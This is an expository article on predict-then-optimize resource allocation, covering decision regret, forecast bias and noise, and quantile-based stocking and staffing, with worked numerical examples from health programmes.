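# Predict-then-optimize pipelines: how forecast errors and biases shape resource allocation

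## How a forecast becomes an allocation

Predict-then-optimize allocates scarce resources in two steps. First, a statistical or machine-learning model forecasts quantities that are unknown when the decision is made, such as how much each patient would gain from a treatment or how many doses each clinic will need. A second procedure then uses these forecasts in place of the true values to choose the best allocation it can find within a fixed budget. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, called this the standard approach to problems that combine prediction and optimisation, and gave vehicle routing, stock control and investment as typical cases.

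Several health programmes use forecasts to allocate resources. Sierra Leone's National Medical Supplies Agency distributes free medicines for mothers and young children according to forecasts of demand at each clinic (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*). In India, the nonprofit ARMMAN forecast how a live call from a health worker would change each mother's listening to its automated health messages, and used those forecasts to choose whom to call each week (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026, *Decisions and Deployment*). Health systems also use commercial algorithms to pick patients for extra help with complex illnesses, and the widely used algorithm examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) forecasts each patient's health-care costs.

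Forecasts are never exactly right, and the optimization step relies almost entirely on them. Some forecast errors don't change anyone's share, but others, sometimes much smaller, send the resource to the wrong person.

### Where the two steps came from

The two steps, prediction and optimization, developed in separate disciplines. Statistics, and later machine learning, used past cases to predict the next one. Operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics, looked for the best plan given the costs, the limits and a probability distribution for whatever was uncertain. In *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics*, Bertsimas and Kallus (2014) observed that operations research had made little use of side information such as web searches or recent sales, while machine learning had mostly left out the decisions that predictions inform. They wrote that it was unclear "how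 to go from a good prediction to a good decision".

In "From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics", Bertsimas and Kallus weighted each past observation by how closely its circumstances resembled the present ones. They then chose the plan that would have performed best against that weighted history, instead of optimising for a single forecast. They tested the method at the distribution arm of an international media company that ships about a billion units a year. Using the company's own records along with data from film websites and web searches, the method closed 88 percent of the gap between a baseline and perfect foresight.

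According to *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Sadana, Chenreddy and colleagues, 2023), Bertsimas and Kallus were probably the first to formalise the two-stage procedure, which trains a model to forecast accurately and then passes its forecasts to an optimiser. The alternative, which much of the field now calls decision-focused learning, trains the model on the quality of the decisions its forecasts lead to. The survey traces that idea back to a 1997 paper by Bengio.

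### The parts of the pipeline

A programme has n candidates for help. For each candidate, it records *features*, written x, which are facts that might be relevant to the forecast. ARMMAN's features included a mother's age, education, income bracket, number of children and stage of pregnancy.

The *forecaster*, f, is a model fitted to past cases. It turns the features x into a *forecast vector*, v̂ = f(x), whose entry v̂ᵢ estimates vᵢ, the true benefit of serving candidate i.

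The *optimiser* takes the forecast vector together with the *feasible set*, S, which contains every allocation that the budget and the other constraints permit. An *allocation*, w, is also a list. Its entry wᵢ is 1 if candidate i gets a place and 0 if not; where the resource comes in amounts, such as boxes of tablets, wᵢ is the amount. If the total benefit is the sum of the benefits of those served, the optimiser's job is to find

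w(v̂) = the allocation w in S that makes v̂·w as large as possible,

where v̂·w stands for v̂₁w₁ + v̂₂w₂ + … + v̂ₙwₙ. When every place costs the same and the budget pays for k of them, this is easy: rank the candidates by forecast and take the top k. Other constraints, such as unequal costs or a network of roads, can call for a proper solver, but the solver plays the same role.

Then comes the *realised outcome*, v·w(v̂). The true benefits v have replaced the forecasts, and all that remains of the forecast is the allocation it led to. Liu (2026), in the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning*, writes the whole pipeline (in slightly different letters) as a chain:

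x → f(x) → w(f(x)) → v·w(f(x))

Working systems add stages between the forecast and the allocation. For each mother, ARMMAN's model forecast four probabilities describing how she would move between listening and not listening, with and without a call. A formula combined these into a priority score, and the system then selected the K mothers with the highest scores.

Why does one number per candidate suffice in the simple case? Features never settle the benefit completely, since two patients with identical records can respond quite differently to the same treatment. But when the total is a plain weighted sum, its expected value depends only on the average benefit of candidates with those features:

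E[v·w | x] = E[v | x]·w

A forecaster that got this average right for every x would therefore lead to the best allocation possible from the features alone. For the same reason, as Elmachtoub and Grigas point out, the weighting scheme of Bertsimas and Kallus differs from the ordinary plug-in method only when the objective is not linear in the unknown quantity. The objective is not linear for medicine stocks, because a surplus in one clinic does not make up for a shortage in another, so the Sierra Leone system forecasts a whole distribution of demand for each clinic and product.

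### Decision regret

To judge a forecaster by its decisions one needs a measure of what its errors cost. *Decision regret* is the value lost, in terms of the true quantities, by acting on the forecast instead of on the truth:

regret(v̂, v) = v·w(v) − v·w(v̂)

The first term is the highest total benefit the budget could have achieved with perfect knowledge, and the second is the total it did achieve. Regret cannot be negative, because w(v) is by definition the best allocation in S for the true benefits.

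Much of the literature minimises a cost c instead of maximising a benefit. This is the same problem with the sign changed. Put c = −v, and the allocation with the largest v·w is the one with the smallest c·w, while regret becomes c·w(ĉ) − c·w(c), which is the same number as before. Elmachtoub and Grigas use the cost form and call it the SPO loss, after their title. Chung and colleagues relied on a switch of this sort in Sierra Leone. Their optimiser minimises unmet demand, but clinic records show the patients who received medicine and not the ones who left without it. Since patients' demand equals consumption plus unmet demand, and the allocation does not alter demand, raising total consumption by one unit lowers unmet demand by one unit. So they evaluated the system on consumption. (The step assumes that clinics do not hand out medicine to people who have no need of it, which seems safe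 enough where medicine is this short.)

The definition doesn't specify which allocation to score when the forecast leaves several tied for best. If a model forecast zero for everybody, every allocation would look equally good, and a scoring rule that assumed the best of the tied options would give this useless model a perfect score. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore assume the worst of the tied options.

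Regret is also hard to observe outside a test, because computing it requires the true benefit for people the programme did not serve, which is usually never known. Positive regret does not prove that the forecaster was poor. If two patients with identical records compete for one place, and one will gain 10 and the other nothing, the right forecast is 5 for each. The expected regret is 5 whoever gets the place, and no model using those records could lower it. Regret is more useful for comparing two forecasters on the same cases, because the perfect-knowledge term is the same for both and cancels.

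### Four people and two places

Suppose a budget can pay to serve two of four people, whose true benefits are 10, 8, 6 and 3. Of the six possible pairs, the first two people give the highest total benefit, 18. Two forecasters predict the benefits as follows:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Total squared error | Served | True total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True benefit | 10 | 8 | 6 | 3 | | 1 and 2 | 18 | |
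| Forecast A | 20 | 16 | 7 | 1 | 169 | 1 and 2 | 18 | 0 |
| Forecast B | 9 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 3 | 3.42 | 1 and 3 | 16 | 2 |

Forecast A is very inaccurate. It doubles the benefit of the first two people, and its squared error is 100 + 64 + 1 + 4 = 169. But those two people still rank highest, so the budget correctly goes to them. Forecast B is never off by more than 1.1, and its squared error of 1 + 1.21 + 1.21 + 0 = 3.42 is about a fiftieth of A's. But it puts person 2 slightly too low and person 3 slightly too high, and the cut-off falls between them. A true gap of 2 in favour of person 2 becomes a forecast gap of 0.2 in favour of person 3, and the programme loses 2 of a possible 18 in benefit. If the forecasts of 6.9 and 7.1 were swapped, regret would jump from 2 to 0.

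In their survey *Decision-Focused Learning*, Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) use a small example to show that forecasts with the same squared error can lead to different decisions. Two items are worth 2.5 and 3, and only one can be chosen. Forecasts of (1.5, 3) and (2.5, 2) both have a squared error of 1, but the first leads to the right item and the second to the wrong one, with a regret of 0.5. A forecast of (0.5, 3) has a squared error of 4 but no regret, because it still ranks the second item higher.

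The pattern in these toy cases also appears in larger tests. In the portfolio experiments of *Autocorrelated Optimize-via-Estimate* (2026), on simulated and real data, the most accurate model often did not have the lowest regret, and the model that did sometimes had twice the prediction error.

### Systematic bias and noise

Forecast errors of the same size can be *systematic bias*, which leans the same way on average for everyone or for one group, or *noise*, which averages out to zero. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), a study of people's forecasts of geopolitical events, illustrates the difference with a coin. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and a person has to state the probability of two heads. Without further information, the right answer is 0.25. Someone who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time is biased and will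 say 0.36 in every round. Someone else hears the result of an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first of the two, and says 0.5 after a head and 0 after a tail. These answers average 0.25, so they are unbiased, but they are noisy because they vary with something unrelated to the outcome.

A person who hears the real first toss will also say 0.5 half the time and 0 the other half, but this variation reflects information and makes the forecasts better. So a forecaster whose numbers vary a lot between candidates is not necessarily noisy.

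In an allocation the error for candidate i is v̂ᵢ − vᵢ, and for any set of candidates

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors.

The first part measures bias, which is the average error, and the second measures how much the errors scatter around that average. Forecast A's errors are 10, 8, 1 and −2, which average 4.25. Its mean squared error of 42.25 splits into about 18.1 from bias and 24.2 from scatter. Forecast B has an average error of −0.25, so nearly all of its much smaller mean squared error comes from scatter.

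Mean squared error adds squared bias and variance together, so it doesn't separate the two. A model that is always 3 too high has a mean squared error of 9, and so does an unbiased model that is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low. Averaging errors across groups can also hide bias. If forecasts run 2 too high for town clinics and 2 too low for an equal number of rural clinics, the average error is zero, even though the forecasts for both groups are biased.

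Four people are also far too few to tell whether Forecast A came from a biased model or from a noisy one that happened to forecast high. Satopää and colleagues consider bias and noise difficult, arguably impossible, to separate in forecasts of a single event, and their method needs forecasts of many events. The distinction matters in practice because bias and noise need different remedies. Averaging several independent forecasts reduces noise but does not remove a bias they all share, no matter how many are averaged.

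## When a forecast error changes who gets what

In the four-person example, Forecast A led to the right pair and Forecast B to the wrong one, even though A was far less accurate. The reason is easiest to see when the total benefit is a weighted sum, v·w, where the benefits v are unknown and the feasible set S is known in advance. Such problems are *linear* in the unknown quantities, and they include choosing the best k candidates, matching people to places and finding the shortest route through a network. Forecasts of demand and capacity often enter a problem in other ways, which the next section covers.

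In a linear problem, the optimiser needs only the average benefit given the features, E[v | x], called the *conditional mean*. Suppose one place is left. Patient A would gain 6 for certain, and patient B would gain either 0 or 14 with equal chance. Serving A yields 6 on average and serving B yields 7, so a programme that wants the largest expected total should serve B. If B's possible gains were 5 and 9 instead, the risk would be much smaller but the choice would be the same. The forecaster therefore doesn't have to learn how widely benefits vary, or whether one patient's benefit tends to rise with another's. A decision-maker who dislikes risk, such as an investor who accepts a lower return for a steadier one, would need more than the mean because the objective is then no longer linear.

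### One cone for each allocation

When two candidates compete for one place, it goes to the one with the higher forecast. On a plane with candidate 1's forecast, v̂₁, on the horizontal axis and candidate 2's, v̂₂, on the vertical, candidate 1 gets the place at every point below the diagonal v̂₁ = v̂₂, and candidate 2 gets it at every point above. A large change in the forecasts, from (9, 1) to (2, 1.9), leaves the place with candidate 1, but a small further change to (1.9, 2) gives it to candidate 2.

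With more candidates the same thing happens in more dimensions. For each allocation w, collect all the forecasts that make w the best choice:

C(w) = all v̂ such that v̂·w ≥ v̂·u for every other allocation u in S.

Each of these sets is a *cone*, meaning that it contains every positive multiple of any forecast in it. The cones fill the whole space of forecasts and meet only at their boundaries, where two or more allocations tie for best. Choosing two people out of four gives six possible pairs, and so six cones. The cone for persons 1 and 2 contains every forecast that puts both of them at least as high as persons 3 and 4. Forecast A (20, 16, 7, 1) lies well inside it. Forecast B (9, 6.9, 7.1, 3) lies just outside it, in the cone for persons 1 and 3.

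How far a forecast can move before the allocation changes depends on its distance from the nearest boundary. Liu, Grigas and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization*, use a formula for this distance, which in the notation for benefits is

distance(v̂) = the smallest value, over all other allocations u, of v̂·(w(v̂) − u) / ‖w(v̂) − u‖.

The bars denote ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. The numerator is the chosen allocation's forecast advantage over a rival, and the denominator is how much the two allocations differ. With k equal-cost places, the nearest rival swaps the last person in for the first person out. Those two allocations are √2 apart, so the distance is the forecast gap at the cut-off divided by √2. For the true benefits of 10, 8, 6 and 3, the gap is 8 − 6 = 2 and the distance is about 1.41.

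Liu and colleagues prove that if the error is shorter than this distance, the forecast leads to the same allocation as the truth. This holds whether the distance is measured from the truth or from the forecast, which is useful because a programme has only its forecast. Forecast B's error has length √3.42, or about 1.85, and Forecast A's has length 13, so the guarantee covers neither. Forecast A still leads to the same allocation as the truth because its error points away from the boundary.

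Each cone contains a range of forecast directions because the feasible set has corners. Elmachtoub and Grigas compare a polygon with an ellipse. On the ellipse, any change in the forecast's direction moves the best decision along the edge, so a forecast that points even slightly away from the truth gives a slightly wrong decision. Choosing whom to serve is a problem with corners, so many forecast errors don't change the decision.

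### How regret responds to the forecast

Several properties of decision regret follow from the cones. Liu (2026) states them for costs, and they also hold for benefits with the sign changed.

Multiplying every forecast by the same positive number α leaves regret unchanged, so regret(αv̂, v) = regret(v̂, v). For example, multiplying Forecast B by 10 gives (90, 69, 71, 30), and the optimiser still picks persons 1 and 3, for a regret of 2. If everyone's true benefit were ten times as large, the same choice would have a regret of 20.

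Regret is piecewise constant in the forecast, changing only when the allocation changes. Suppose the forecasts for persons 1, 2 and 4 are exactly right, at 10, 8 and 3, and the forecast for person 3 rises from zero. Regret stays at 0 until that forecast passes 8, then jumps to 2 and stays there however high the forecast goes. If person 4's forecast rises instead, regret also jumps when the forecast passes 8, but it jumps to 5, because person 4 gains only 3 from the place that person 2 loses. The size of the jump depends on the true benefits of the people who gain and lose the place, not on the size of the forecast error. Between jumps the slope is zero, so a learning algorithm can't use it to tell which way to adjust the model.

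If an error grows without changing direction, regret never falls. Forecast B's errors are −1, −1.1, 1.1 and 0. At nine tenths of that size, the forecasts for persons 2 and 3 are 7.01 and 6.99, and regret is 0. At full size, regret is 2. At eight times the size, the optimiser picks persons 3 and 4, the worst pair available, and regret is 9. Forecast A therefore did better than Forecast B because of the direction of its error.

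*An upper limit.* Regret is at most the size of the feasible set times the length of the forecast error, where the size of S is the greatest distance between any two allocations in it. To see why, write w for the best allocation under the truth and ŵ for the one the forecast leads to. Then

regret = v·(w − ŵ) = (v − v̂)·(w − ŵ) + v̂·(w − ŵ).

The last term is never positive, because ŵ is the best allocation for v̂. The first term is at most ‖v − v̂‖ times ‖w − ŵ‖, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and ‖w − ŵ‖ is at most the diameter of S.

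In the four-person example, the two most different allocations have nobody in common, and the distance between them is 2. The limit on regret for Forecast B is therefore 2 × 1.85 = 3.7, and its actual regret is 2. For Forecast A the limit is 26, which is more than the 18 the programme could achieve at best, and the actual regret is 0. The limit guarantees that regret vanishes as forecasts become perfect, but it is little help in choosing between two imperfect forecasters.

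### Expected regret and the mean

So far the true benefits have been fixed numbers. When they vary among people with the same features, even the best forecast has some regret, as with the two patients with identical records. Write μ for the conditional mean and V for the benefits that actually occur. Then

E[regret(v̂, V)] − E[regret(μ, V)] = regret(v̂, μ).

The left side is the *excess expected regret*, which is how much worse the forecast does on average than the best possible forecast. The right side is the regret of the forecast if the benefits equaled their mean. The expected regret of any forecast is E[V·w(V)] − μ·w(v̂), because the allocation does not depend on the V that occurs. Subtracting the expected regret of forecasting μ cancels the first term and leaves μ·w(μ) − μ·w(v̂), which is the right side.

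Suppose there is one place, patient A will gain 10 or 0 with equal chance, and patient B will gain 4 for certain. The best forecast is the mean, (5, 4), so A gets the place. This loses 4 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an expected regret of 2. With a forecast of (3, 4), B gets the place. This loses 6 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an expected regret of 3. The difference of 1 equals the regret of choosing B if both gains equal their means, 5 − 4.

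Decision analysts call the unavoidable part, here 2, the *expected value of perfect information*. Aldridge (2026), in *Regret Equals Covariance*, shows that it can't exceed the length of the longest allocation in S times the square root of the total variance of the benefits, here 1 × √25 = 5. This part is the same for every forecaster, so a comparison at the mean ranks forecasters correctly but understates each one's regret.

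### Harmless and harmful biases

A bias that multiplies every forecast by the same positive factor never changes the choice, for any feasible set and with equal or unequal costs, provided the forecasts are the only numbers in the objective. If the optimiser subtracts a known price from each forecast benefit before adding them up, doubling the forecasts can change the choice.

Adding the same amount to every forecast does not change the ranking of allocations if the programme must fill exactly k places. Adding 5 to each person's forecast, for example, adds 5k to the forecast total of every allocation. Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty*, prove more generally that any part of the unknown vector that contributes the same amount to every feasible allocation has no effect on the choice. The shift can change the choice if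 the programme may leave places empty. Suppose four people would gain 10, 8, 6 and 3, and each forecast is 9 too low. Only person 1 has a positive forecast, so an optimiser that may serve *up to* two people serves one and loses person 2's benefit of 8.

It also fails when costs differ. Suppose one kind of patient gains 10 from a treatment that costs 4, and another gains 4 from a treatment that costs 2.

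| | Cost | True benefit | Benefit per unit cost | Forecast, 3 too high | Forecast per unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 13 | 3.25 |
| Second kind | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3.5 |

With a budget of 40 and plenty of patients of both kinds, the right choice is to treat ten of the first kind, for a total benefit of 100. The biased forecasts lead to treating twenty of the second kind, for a total of 80. Adding the same amount to both benefit forecasts raises the forecast benefit per unit of money more for the cheaper treatment, so it moves money towards cheap treatments. A bias proportional to cost would have done no harm. For example, adding 1.5 per unit of cost gives forecasts of 16 and 7, or 4 and 3.5 per unit of cost, so the first kind still ranks higher.

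When costs are equal and the number of places is fixed, the optimiser uses only the order of the forecasts, so a distortion that keeps the order does not change who gets a place. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, therefore argue that good treatment decisions do not require accurate or unbiased estimates of the treatment's effect. They add that this is no reason to give up randomised experiments. Some biases even help. *When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?* (2022) considers scores whose bias grows, or at least never shrinks, as the true effect rises. When the bias grows, it widens the gaps between people's scores. If forecasts run 4 too high for someone who would gain 8 and 2 too high for someone who would gain 6, the gap doubles from 2 to 4, and noise is less likely to reverse their order.

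Each of these harmless biases changes everyone's forecast by the same rule. A bias that affects only one group moves that group's members up or down relative to everyone else. A later section covers biases of this kind.

### Marginal recipients

A *marginal recipient* is a person or site close to the cut-off for being served. Small forecast errors can change the outcome only for marginal recipients, because people and sites far from the cut-off get the same result under any plausible forecast.

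The people nearest the cutoff don't necessarily account for most of the loss, because their benefits are nearly equal and ranking them in the wrong order loses little benefit. Suppose two people compete for the last place, and the error in the forecast gap between them follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. If their true benefits differ by 0.2, the forecast reverses their order 46 percent of the time, for an average loss of 0.09. If they differ by 6, the order almost never reverses, and the average loss is 0.008. A gap of 1.5 is close to the worst case, with the order reversing 23 percent of the time and an average loss of 0.34. The largest average losses therefore come from pairs whose true gap is somewhat smaller than the typical error, so noisier forecasts put people further from the cutoff at risk of being wrongly passed over.

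Bennouna and colleagues simulate an employer who wants to hire the best 20 of 100 candidates. The employer can roughly forecast each candidate's value from grades and years of experience, and an interview reveals the value exactly. The researchers compute the smallest set of interviews that guarantees the best possible hires. The employer can hire some candidates and reject others without an interview, and needs to interview only those in between. As the possible error in the forecasts grows, this middle group grows too, and the number of interviews rises from 8 to 24, 31 and 52.

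Constraints also affect who is marginal. When the employer may hire no more than eight people from any one experience level, each level can have its own cut-off, and the four numbers become 8, 28, 43 and 70. A candidate safely above the overall line can be marginal within a crowded level. (Fairness constraints raise a similar question, which a later section takes up.)

### A better fit and a worse route

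Liu gives an example in which the more accurate model leads to worse decisions. A traveller chooses between two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on a feature x, such as the weather, that runs from 0 to 8. The right choice depends only on whether the second route's expected cost is above or below 1, and that cost crosses 1 at about x = 1.

The straight line with the least squared error crosses 1 near x = 4, so a traveller who relies on it takes the wrong route whenever x is between about 1 and 4. Another straight line fits the data much worse but crosses 1 in the right place, and it leads to nearly the best choice everywhere. Squared error gives equal weight to misses of the same size at x = 1 and x = 7, although only the miss at x = 1 is likely to change the route.

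Elmachtoub and Grigas give a similar example in which the costs of both roads vary with x. Forecasting each road's cost with a straight line can lead to the right choice every time, even if neither line fits the costs, as long as the lines cross between x = 0.8 and x = 0.9. Infinitely many pairs of lines do this. Such forecasts would be no use for estimating journey times, and Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest training on a mixture of regret and squared error to avoid them.

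Both examples depend on a model too simple to capture the true relationship. A model flexible enough to learn the conditional mean at every x, trained on enough data, would give both the best fit and the best decisions.

### Collecting data near the cut-off

In the two-route example, Liu recommends measuring the uncertain route mainly where x is between 0 and 2. Observations where x is above 4 would improve the fit, but the choice of route there is already clear. The same reasoning applies whenever each observation costs money, as with a survey, a trial or an interview.

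An analyst can stop collecting data for a case once the forecast's margin of error is smaller than its distance to the nearest boundary where the allocation changes. The margin is the radius within which the true mean almost certainly lies, so more data would almost certainly not change the decision. A standard design would keep sampling wherever the margin is widest, even if every forecast within it led to the same allocation.

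Liu and colleagues tested a version of this rule on synthetic data. Their algorithm collects an observation only when the current forecast is close to a boundary. They compared it with ordinary training on the same number of unselected observations. In a routing problem on a 3×3 grid, with 3,000 observations, ordinary training had 62 times the regret of the selective method. On a 5×5 grid it had 1.85 times the regret. Much of the large gain on the 3×3 grid comes from the test design, because 97 percent of cases there came from regions where the best route was clear, and ordinary training used most of its observations on them. In a pricing problem, the gain depended on the training objective. With squared error, the selective method had somewhat higher average regret, though the difference could be due to chance.

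The scale property suggests another way to choose. Suppose two plausible models forecast the benefits of two options as (4, 2) and (12, 6) for one case, and as (5, 4) and (4, 5) for another. The forecasts are much further apart in the first case, but only in the second do they rank the options differently. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design*, therefore measure disagreement by the angle between forecasts, not their length. They prove that their method can stop collecting data earlier than designs based on forecast uncertainty alone, and it never has to run the optimiser. A large angle doesn't always mean a different decision, though. With one place to fill, (5, 4) and (5, 1) point in quite different directions but lead to the same choice.

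Selective collection also relies on the current model to locate the boundary. If the early forecasts are badly wrong, the programme will collect data around the wrong people, so Liu and colleagues first observe every case for a period. The boundary also moves with the budget. If a programme serves 20 people in 100 and studies those ranked near twentieth, it will know little about those ranked near fiftieth if a larger grant later lets it serve half.

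## Forecasts of demand and capacity

When the total benefit is a weighted sum, the average of each unknown is enough to find the best allocation, but stocking a clinic also depends on how much demand varies. Suppose a clinic holds 100 boxes of a medicine, and demand is equally likely to be 80 or 120 boxes. Either 20 boxes are left over or patients go without 20 boxes. The average shortage is 10 boxes, but a plan that uses average demand in place of actual demand predicts no shortage.

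### Stocking one site

Operations researchers call the simplest version the *newsvendor problem*, after a newspaper seller who must order the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. Each unit costs c, each unit of unmet demand costs a penalty p, which is larger than c, and leftovers are worthless. If D is the unknown demand, an order of w units has an expected cost of

c·w + p·E[max(D − w, 0)].

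One more unit adds c to the cost for certain, and saves p only if demand turns out to exceed w. It is therefore worth ordering as long as p·P(D > w) is greater than c. The best order is the point where the two are equal:

P(D > w) = c/p, which is the same as P(D ≤ w) = (p − c)/p.

In words, the seller should order the (p − c)/p *quantile* of demand, the level that demand stays at or below with that probability.

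If each unit ordered costs 1 and each unit of unmet demand incurs a penalty of 4, the order that minimizes expected cost is the 75th percentile of demand. For normally distributed demand with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, that order is about 113. Its expected cost is 125.4, against 131.9 for an order of 100. A more accurate forecast of the mean would not close this gap, because 100 is already the exact mean. *A bilevel framework for decision-making under uncertainty with contextual information* (2020) describes the mean forecast as "fundamentally inconsistent" for this problem, in the statistical sense that it stays wrong however much data is available.

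The prices determine whether to order more or less than mean demand. With a penalty of 2, the target is the median, which equals the mean for a normal distribution, so the best order is 100. With a penalty of 1.25, the best order is 83.

Ordering the mean adds little cost when demand is large and steady. If mean demand were 10,000 with a standard deviation of 100, ordering the mean would cost 0.3 percent more than the best order, compared with 5 percent in the example above. Planners of call centres and hospitals often rely on this when they replace random arrivals with the average arrival rate, a method known as *fluid approximation*. Er and Liu (2025) explain in *Decision-Focused Bias Correction for Fluid Approximation* that the method's error vanishes as the system grows, but can be substantial when average demand is small and varies a lot.

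### Two sites sharing a fixed stock

Suppose two clinics share 250 boxes, and the goal is to minimize the expected shortage. Average demand is 100 boxes at each clinic, with a standard deviation of 10 at the steady clinic and 40 at the variable one.

Correct forecasts of mean demand don't determine how to split the 250 boxes between the two clinics. If each clinic needed exactly 100 boxes, any split that gave both at least 100 would avoid a shortage. An even split of 125 each is a natural choice among these, but it leaves the clinic with steady demand with a 0.6 percent risk of running out and the clinic with variable demand with a 27 percent risk.

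At that point, the last box at the steady clinic has a 0.6 percent chance of being needed, and an extra box at the variable clinic has a 27 percent chance. Moving boxes across reduces the expected shortage until the two risks are equal, which happens when both clinics hold the same number of standard deviations, z, above their mean:

(100 + 10z) + (100 + 40z) = 250, so z = 1.

The best split is therefore 110 and 140 boxes, which gives each clinic about a 16 percent risk of running out. The expected shortage falls from 6.5 boxes to 4.2. Although the risks are equal, the clinic with more variable demand accounts for 3.3 of those 4.2 boxes, because its shortages are larger when they occur.

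When there are too few boxes to meet the total mean forecast, the clinic with less predictable demand should get fewer of them. With 180 boxes, the same equation gives z = −0.4, so the steady clinic gets 96 and the other gets 84. Both clinics will probably run out, and under an equal split the last box would be more likely to be used at the steady clinic. With exactly 200 boxes, z is 0 and each clinic should get its mean forecast.

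### Where the unknown enters

Many allocation problems have two decisions, one made before the unknown quantity is revealed and one made after. For example, a hospital hires staff in advance and assigns them to patients once the patients arrive. Liu's tutorial compares four versions of such a problem that differ in where the unknown quantity appears, and knowing its mean is enough in only one of them.

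| What is unknown | Example | Does the mean suffice? | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price of the first decision | Choosing a route before knowing the traffic | Yes | |
| The price of the second decision | Paying to keep two routes open, then choosing after the traffic report | No | Generally the whole distribution |
| A limit, with costs only on the first decision | Hiring enough nurses to treat every patient | No | A quantile, if there is only one limit |
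| A limit, with costs on the second decision | Ordering stock, then paying a penalty for each patient who goes without | No | Sometimes a quantile or another single number |

*Unknown prices.* Suppose each of two routes costs 2 or 10 with equal chance, independently of the other. A driver who must choose in advance pays 6 on average on either route. A driver who can wait for the traffic report pays 10 only when both routes are slow, which happens a quarter of the time, and 2 otherwise, for an average of 4. Keeping the second route open is worth 2, but it would appear to be worth nothing if the driver replaced both costs with their mean of 6.

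*Unknown limits.* If a hospital needs 100 nurses on an average day, with a standard deviation of 20, hiring 100 leaves it short on half of all days. To have enough on 95 percent of days, it needs about 133, the 95th percentile of demand. When capacity is uncertain, the safe number is below the mean. A clinic that can offer 100 appointments on average, with the same standard deviation, can promise only about 67 and still honour them all on 95 percent of days.

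When a plan must meet several limits at once, the right quantile depends on how the uncertain quantities vary together. Suppose two wards each need 100 nurses on average, nurses can't move between them, and the hospital wants both wards to have enough on 95 percent of days. If demand in the two wards always rises and falls together, 133 nurses in each is enough. If demand in each ward is independent, each needs about 139, because one ward can fall short on a day when the other doesn't. The hospital can't work out which number to use from separate forecasts for each ward, however accurate they are.

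### When no single forecast works

In the two-clinic example, forecasts of 110 and 140 would lead the optimiser to the best split, because sending those amounts would be the only way to avoid a predicted shortage. Homem-de-Mello, Valencia and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Outside the Box*, prove that a forecast leading to the best decision exists for a large class of two-decision problems in which demand is uncertain but the costs of the second decision are known. The class includes many inventory, energy and logistics problems.

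Their proof constructs the forecast from the best decision, just as 110 and 140 came from the best split, so finding it this way is as hard as solving the full problem. The forecast may also describe demand that could never occur. If one clinic were always quiet in the months when the other was busy, demand would never be 110 and 140 at once, but those forecasts would still lead to the best split. Homem-de-Mello and colleagues use the result to argue for decision-focused learning, which later sections cover.

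Er and Liu show that with several resources there may be no such forecast. In their example, a service has two types of customer and three kinds of capacity. Two kinds are specialised, one for each customer type, and one unit of each costs 9 in total. The third is flexible, can serve either type and costs 6 per unit. Demand is equally likely to be three customers of the first type or three of the second, and each customer turned away costs 30 or 32, depending on type.

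The best plan is to buy three units of flexible capacity for 18, which covers both possibilities. But once a forecast fixes the number of customers of each type, specialised capacity is always cheaper, so the optimiser never buys flexible capacity. The best single forecast is three customers of each type, which leads to a cost of 27. The mean forecast, 1.5 customers of each type, leads the optimiser to buy 1.5 units of each specialised kind for 13.5. This leaves 1.5 customers unserved in either case and brings the expected total cost to 60.

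Unlike in the two-clinic case, the service must choose three capacities from a demand forecast that contains only two numbers. Flexible capacity is valuable only because demand is uncertain, and planning for a single forecast ignores that uncertainty. Er and Liu prove that a suitable forecast exists for every possible demand pattern exactly when each kind of capacity that is ever worth buying is, for at least one type of customer it can serve, the cheapest option and no more expensive than turning that customer away. If each item has its own capacity, the condition holds and the right forecast for each item is a quantile of its demand.

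Even when the condition fails, a suitable forecast may exist for the demand at hand, and Er and Liu give a procedure for finding it. They tested the procedure on simulated demand for six types of patient, four of them based on hourly arrivals at an emergency department in Iowa. With 20 weeks of data, its plans cost 62.5 percent less than plans based on mean demand. Much of this gap is due to the prices. A unit of capacity cost 40 to 80 for a whole day, while each unserved patient cost 120 to 175. Where a staff pool served a single type of patient, the right capacity was therefore around the 98th or 99th percentile of hourly demand, well above the mean.

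### Forecasting a quantile

If the decision calls for a known quantile, the forecaster can learn it directly. Ban and Rudin (2019), in *The big data newsvendor*, fit a rule that sets the order from features such as the day of the week, choosing the one that would have cost least on past data. With a unit cost of 1 and a penalty of 4, each surplus unit costs 1 and each missing unit costs 3, because the seller pays the penalty but saves the cost of buying the unit. Minimising the average cost gives the 75th percentile of demand, whereas minimising squared error gives the mean. Statisticians already used the same loss for *quantile regression*, as *From Contextual Data to Newsvendor Decisions* (2023) points out.

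Ban and Rudin prove that an order based on the quantile of all past demand, without features, stays wrong even with unlimited data. If demand is high on some days and low on others, the pooled quantile is too low for the busy days and too high for the quiet ones.

"The Big Data Newsvendor" (Ban and Rudin, 2019) tests several methods for setting nurse staffing levels in the emergency room of a large British teaching hospital, using 1,344 past observations (16 weeks at two-hour intervals). It assumes that an agency nurse costs 2.5 times as much as a regular one and sets the staffing target at the 71st percentile of demand. This target counts the agency nurse's full wage as the cost of being one nurse short. The newsvendor rule counts only the extra cost over a regular nurse, which would put the target at the 60th percentile.

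The best method, which weights past cases much as Bertsimas and Kallus do, cut costs by 24 percent compared with a standard practice of staffing by day of the week. A version of quantile regression cut them by 23 percent but took 114 seconds to compute a staffing level, compared with 0.05 seconds for the weighting method.

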